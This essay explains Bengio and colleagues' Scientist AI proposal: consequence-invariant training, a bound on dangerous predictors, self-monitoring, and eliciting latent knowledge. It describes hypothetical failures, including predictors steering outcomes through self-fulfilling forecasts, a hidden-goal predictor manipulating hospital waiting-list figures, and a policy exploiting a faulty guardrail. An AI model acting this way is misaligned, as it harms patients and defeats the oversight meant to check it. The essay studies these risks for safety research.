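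### What consequence-invariant training forbids

Training uses an objective, J, that measures how far a predictor Q is from the posterior P_n. J is never negative, and it is zero only when Q and P_n agree on every query. Bengio and colleagues require any concrete design to meet these conditions. They also specify what rewriting the data must achieve, but do not give a finished algorithm for it.

The rule of consequence-invariance forbids any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects are real, predicted or desired. Engineers therefore can't keep whichever version of a predictor later proves most accurate, since that could favour a version that makes the world easier to predict. They can compare versions on old records and add new records to a larger dataset for a later training run.

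The rule does allow the predictor to learn what its answers would cause. The guardrail depends on such forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues also express the idea as a symmetry. If possible futures are swapped in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. An objective that favoured a predictor for bringing about one of two outcomes that were equally likely beforehand would break this symmetry, because swapping the outcomes would reverse the preference.

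Their example is the random walk described earlier, in which a number z goes up or down by one at each step and any announced probability of going up between 0.25 and 0.75 makes itself true. Write b(z) for the announced probability minus one half. Swapping up and down turns z into −z, so a predictor with this symmetry must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z).

The predictor that steered the number to 100 announced 0.75 at every position below 100, including 50 and −50. The symmetry requires 0.25 at −50, so it rules this predictor out. But a predictor that steers towards zero announces 0.25 at 50 and 0.75 at −50, which satisfies the symmetry. Bengio and colleagues point out this exception. If the number instead moves around a circle from a random starting point, no position is special, and the symmetry rules out steering towards any of them.

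It is unclear how much protection this gives in the hospital, because real outcomes rarely have such obvious mirror images. Bengio and colleagues say the protection depends on how many symmetries the predictor's queries can express, which they don't analyse. They apply the requirement to the training process rather than to each predictor, because an untrained predictor's errors would almost certainly break the symmetry. They also acknowledge that the requirement is hard to test from outside, and that its exact relation to the rule about training signals is still unknown.

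### The bound on dangerous predictors

Real training stops before it reaches the exact posterior, and the remaining errors might combine by chance to allow harm. The main theorem of Bengio and colleagues bounds the probability of this. They call a predictor *dangerous* if, under the posterior, using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm H by more than A_safe over the whole period of use, compared with never answering.

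They then group predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with about the same value of J. At every training step t,

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left-hand side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step t, given its random starting point and other random choices. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training. C_bad limits the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

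The proof starts within each band, where the share of dangerous predictors is at most R_shell before training and grows by a factor of at most C_bad during training. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the overall probability of a dangerous predictor, because it is an average over the bands. For example, if R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, that probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice, so the theorem is only as convincing as the arguments that each factor is small.

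For R_shell, they argue that causing a difficult harm takes many errors of the right kind. Suppose the Scientist AI checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 initially healthy users. They assume this harm would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20000. They offer this number only as an illustration.

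Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, made an earlier version of this argument using Go. If one move in 100 is good and a player needs 100 good moves, random play finds a winning strategy with probability 10^−200. Yet AlphaZero learned to win at Go because its training rewarded winning. So rarity alone offers little protection against a bad behaviour if the training signal favours it. Consequence-invariance is supposed to remove that signal and so keep C_bad small.

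The comparison within loss bands also makes the claim about R_shell stronger than it may seem. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained the guarantee as protection against anything that a randomly initialised network couldn't do, and asked what evil could come from such a network. Almost all random networks are harmless because they are incompetent. But the theorem also covers the very few with low loss, which predict the world well, so the claim that few of those are dangerous can't rest on incompetence.

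### If the errors share a cause

The figure of 10^−20000 holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose one in a million predictors in some band interprets growing dependence on a chatbot as recovery. That single misconception could produce all 10,000 errors, in which case R_shell would be at least one in a million.

The theorem doesn't assume independence, because R_shell is the actual share of dangerous predictors, whatever the cause of their errors. Bengio and colleagues also argue that such a misconception would conflict with the predictor's other answers. For example, the predictor might give different probabilities to two wordings of the same claim, which the objective penalises. Predictors with the misconception should therefore fall in bands with a higher loss. But R_shell comes from the worst band, so the higher loss helps only if training rarely produces predictors in that band.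 An appendix therefore gives a more detailed bound that weights each band by the probability that training is in it.

The appendix also replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. In the simplest case, a predictor's errors on a million queries form a vector in a million dimensions, and every direction is equally likely. Suppose 10,000 of those queries matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if its errors on them make up at least 2% of the vector's squared length. The average share is 1%, and the paper's formula gives a probability below 10^−849 of reaching 2%.

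A shared misconception would make errors in some directions much more likely than in others. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument weakens, and could fail, if harmful errors lie along directions in which many networks can vary with little effect on the loss. The theorem still holds, but the objection removes the main reason to think that its bound is astronomically small.

They propose training many networks and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, although finding none wouldn't confirm it. For C_bad, they propose testing whether information available during training, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which networks in a band are dangerous. If it does, training might favour those networks by accident.

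### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns harm from the predictor's own coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude other dangers, including deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data or computing power, adversarial queries and agentic scaffolds. The theorem also covers only one predictor at a time, so two hospitals whose predictors respond to each other's forecasts would need a separate analysis.

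They also assume that the exact posterior would be safe behind its guardrail over the whole period of use. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this. If the assumption were false, training would lead towards a dangerous predictor. The bands with the lowest loss would probably contain mostly dangerous predictors, so R_shell would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless.

The paper also offers a weaker result that holds however large C_bad is. As computing power grows and the predictor approaches the posterior, the guarded system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This result still assumes that the posterior is safe, and it does not guarantee safety if the predictor's training stopped early.

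### Using the same network to act and to check

Bengio described the agent to 80,000 Hours as a single network that answers two kinds of question. It serves as the policy when it estimates the probability of actions that would achieve the user's goal safely, and as the guardrail when it estimates the probability of harm. He would train both together, because developers who control both don't have to set the policy against the guardrail.

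In the invented hospital, suppose the network puts the risk of serious harm from striking patients off at 0.001, when it is really 0.90. A separately trained policy, rewarded for success whenever the guardrail allows an action, would learn to exploit this error by striking patients off every time. If the policy is instead the network's own forecast of the action, given success without harm, the same error raises the probability of striking patients off only from 0.0005 to 0.005, and the total probability of serious harm from 0.0045 to 0.0083.

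This kind of consistency isn't enough for harder goals. If the goal is to empty the waiting list tonight, the forecast itself gives a 95% probability to striking patients off, and the faulty guardrail allows it. Bengio would also train the policy to avoid over-optimising where the guardrail is uncertain. That would help here only if the network rated its estimate of 0.001 as unreliable.

The existing proof may not cover joint training, because consequence-invariance rules out training signals based on predicted effects as well as real ones. Training the policy's answers to match the posterior would meet this condition, since that is also prediction. Rewarding the network for actions with good predicted results would violate it, and the same weights also produce the harm estimates. Bengio and colleagues warn that training the predictor through its own interactions, with feedback from their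 effects, would bring back the pressure they want to exclude. Whether the predictor's guarantee extends to the agent therefore depends on how developers train the policy.

An agent and a guardrail that share a network also share its errors. In the interview, Rob Wiblin said that, as he understood it, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, and he asked why a company would trust a model to monitor itself if it didn't already trust the model. Bengio agreed with the criticism. His own agent would also check itself, so his answer has to be that its training gives the network no reason to deceive. That addresses deliberate deception, but an unintentional error in the network could still lead the policy to favor a harmful action and the guardrail to rate it as safe.

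Bengio thinks the agent could learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened as a result. It could also choose experiments by how much information they would provide, while the guardrail rejects dangerous ones. He said the mathematics behind the predictor could be reused to give the agent the same kind of guarantee. In its statement of 2 July 2026, LawZero described agentic extensions as current research.

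The experiments Bengio described were also still plans. In one, researchers would train small models, with fewer than about ten billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, they would continue training a larger existing model with the new objective and measure whether deception falls. The second approach is cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantee, which requires training from scratch. It also makes any loss of ability hard to measure. Bengio said his team had found that most openly available models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the tests.

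### When a classification becomes a move

Some critics doubt that anyone can keep the predictor separate from the agent, because a predictor, like Karnofsky's tools, is so close to being an agent. For example, a program that grades chess moves becomes a chess player once somebody always plays its top-graded move, even though the program itself has not changed.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system can be an agent even if the predictor isn't. They aim to put the goal in code that people can read, and to prevent training from giving the network another goal.

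That difference can matter even when the outputs look alike. If a manager picks the action with the lowest predicted success, an honest predictor's figures stay the same, so the hospital does nothing. A predictor with a hidden goal of reducing recorded waits would give the lowest figure to removing patients from the waiting list, because its predictions depend on how people will use them.

The separation is a matter of degree. Training is more likely to produce an agent when it rewards results in the world, tracks those results over long periods and lets the system respond to them quickly. Training on a fixed dataset does none of these things, but it could still produce goals by accident. Agency may also help solve hard problems. If a predictor needs much more computing power than an agent to reach the same ability, the extra training could give accidental goals more chances to form. Bengio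 told 80,000 Hours that he expects the reverse, because a model that learns causes should reason better than a similar model that imitates text. The planned comparisons could test this at a small scale.

So the objection doesn't defeat the proposal for the predictor, but it shows that systems built on a safe predictor aren't automatically safe.

### Beliefs that never reach words

A network may also contain information that its answers don't reveal. Researchers call extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). This is hard because developers can train a model to give the answers people would give, but they have no labelled examples of what the model has inferred.

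Bengio and colleagues have a partial solution. The Explainer writes its intermediate statements in ordinary language, and the predictor gives each one a probability. These probabilities feed into the final answer, and training penalises inconsistencies among them. For example, the system might justify a low risk estimate for closing a ward by stating that another ward has enough beds. An auditor could then ask the predictor whether that ward has enough beds, and a low probability would expose the faulty argument.

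They concede that some beliefs inside the network might never appear in such statements. They reply that a hidden process using those beliefs to cause harm would still have to produce many false safety judgments, so the argument again depends on the theorem and its assumptions about rare, coordinated errors.

Bengio argued in his 2025 talk that full disclosure isn't necessary for safety. With enough data and computing power, the predictor might still leave out some of what it has learned, but people could trust its confident answers. A scaffold that rejects an action whenever the predictor's answer is uncertain would lose some useful work without allowing more harm. Like the accuracy results, this holds only in the limit.

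He also said he couldn't completely rule out the risk that the meaning of the intermediate statements might drift. In the hospital, "the patient is safe" could come to mean that nobody has reported a problem. The predictor could then answer confidently and consistently about the wrong thing. Bengio suggested testing whether the statements keep their ordinary meaning, and the 2026 paper proposes comparing answers across paraphrases, translations and contradictory claims. Such tests could catch many changes of meaning but might miss one that matters only in situations the testers hadn't thought of.

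### Whether it can come in time

Even a sound design could arrive too late to influence the companies building the most capable agents. Wiblin raised this worry with Bengio in the 80,000 Hours interview. He also described the case for improving existing systems first. If patches could cut the risk of disaster from 50% to 10%, they would be worth four times as much as a better design that eliminated the remaining risk.

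Bengio replied that researchers should do both. He considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable and thinks relying on one approach would be foolish, though he doesn't claim that current methods are certain to fail. He also argued that the Scientist AI could use the same types of network and much of the same data as existing models, so developers wouldn't have to start from nothing.

His plan is meant to produce something useful however much time is left. The first product would be a guardrail for existing agents, perhaps made by retraining an openly available model. It wouldn't have the full guarantee, but he thinks it would reduce the risk and allow more time to build the more ambitious version. Full-scale training from scratch would cost billions of dollars. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments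 for more. He hopes small demonstrations will persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest.

This is a good answer for the guardrail, which needs less computing power and can be added to existing systems. It is weaker for the agent, which would probably need as much computing power as the leading models. Bengio said the agent might take years rather than months.
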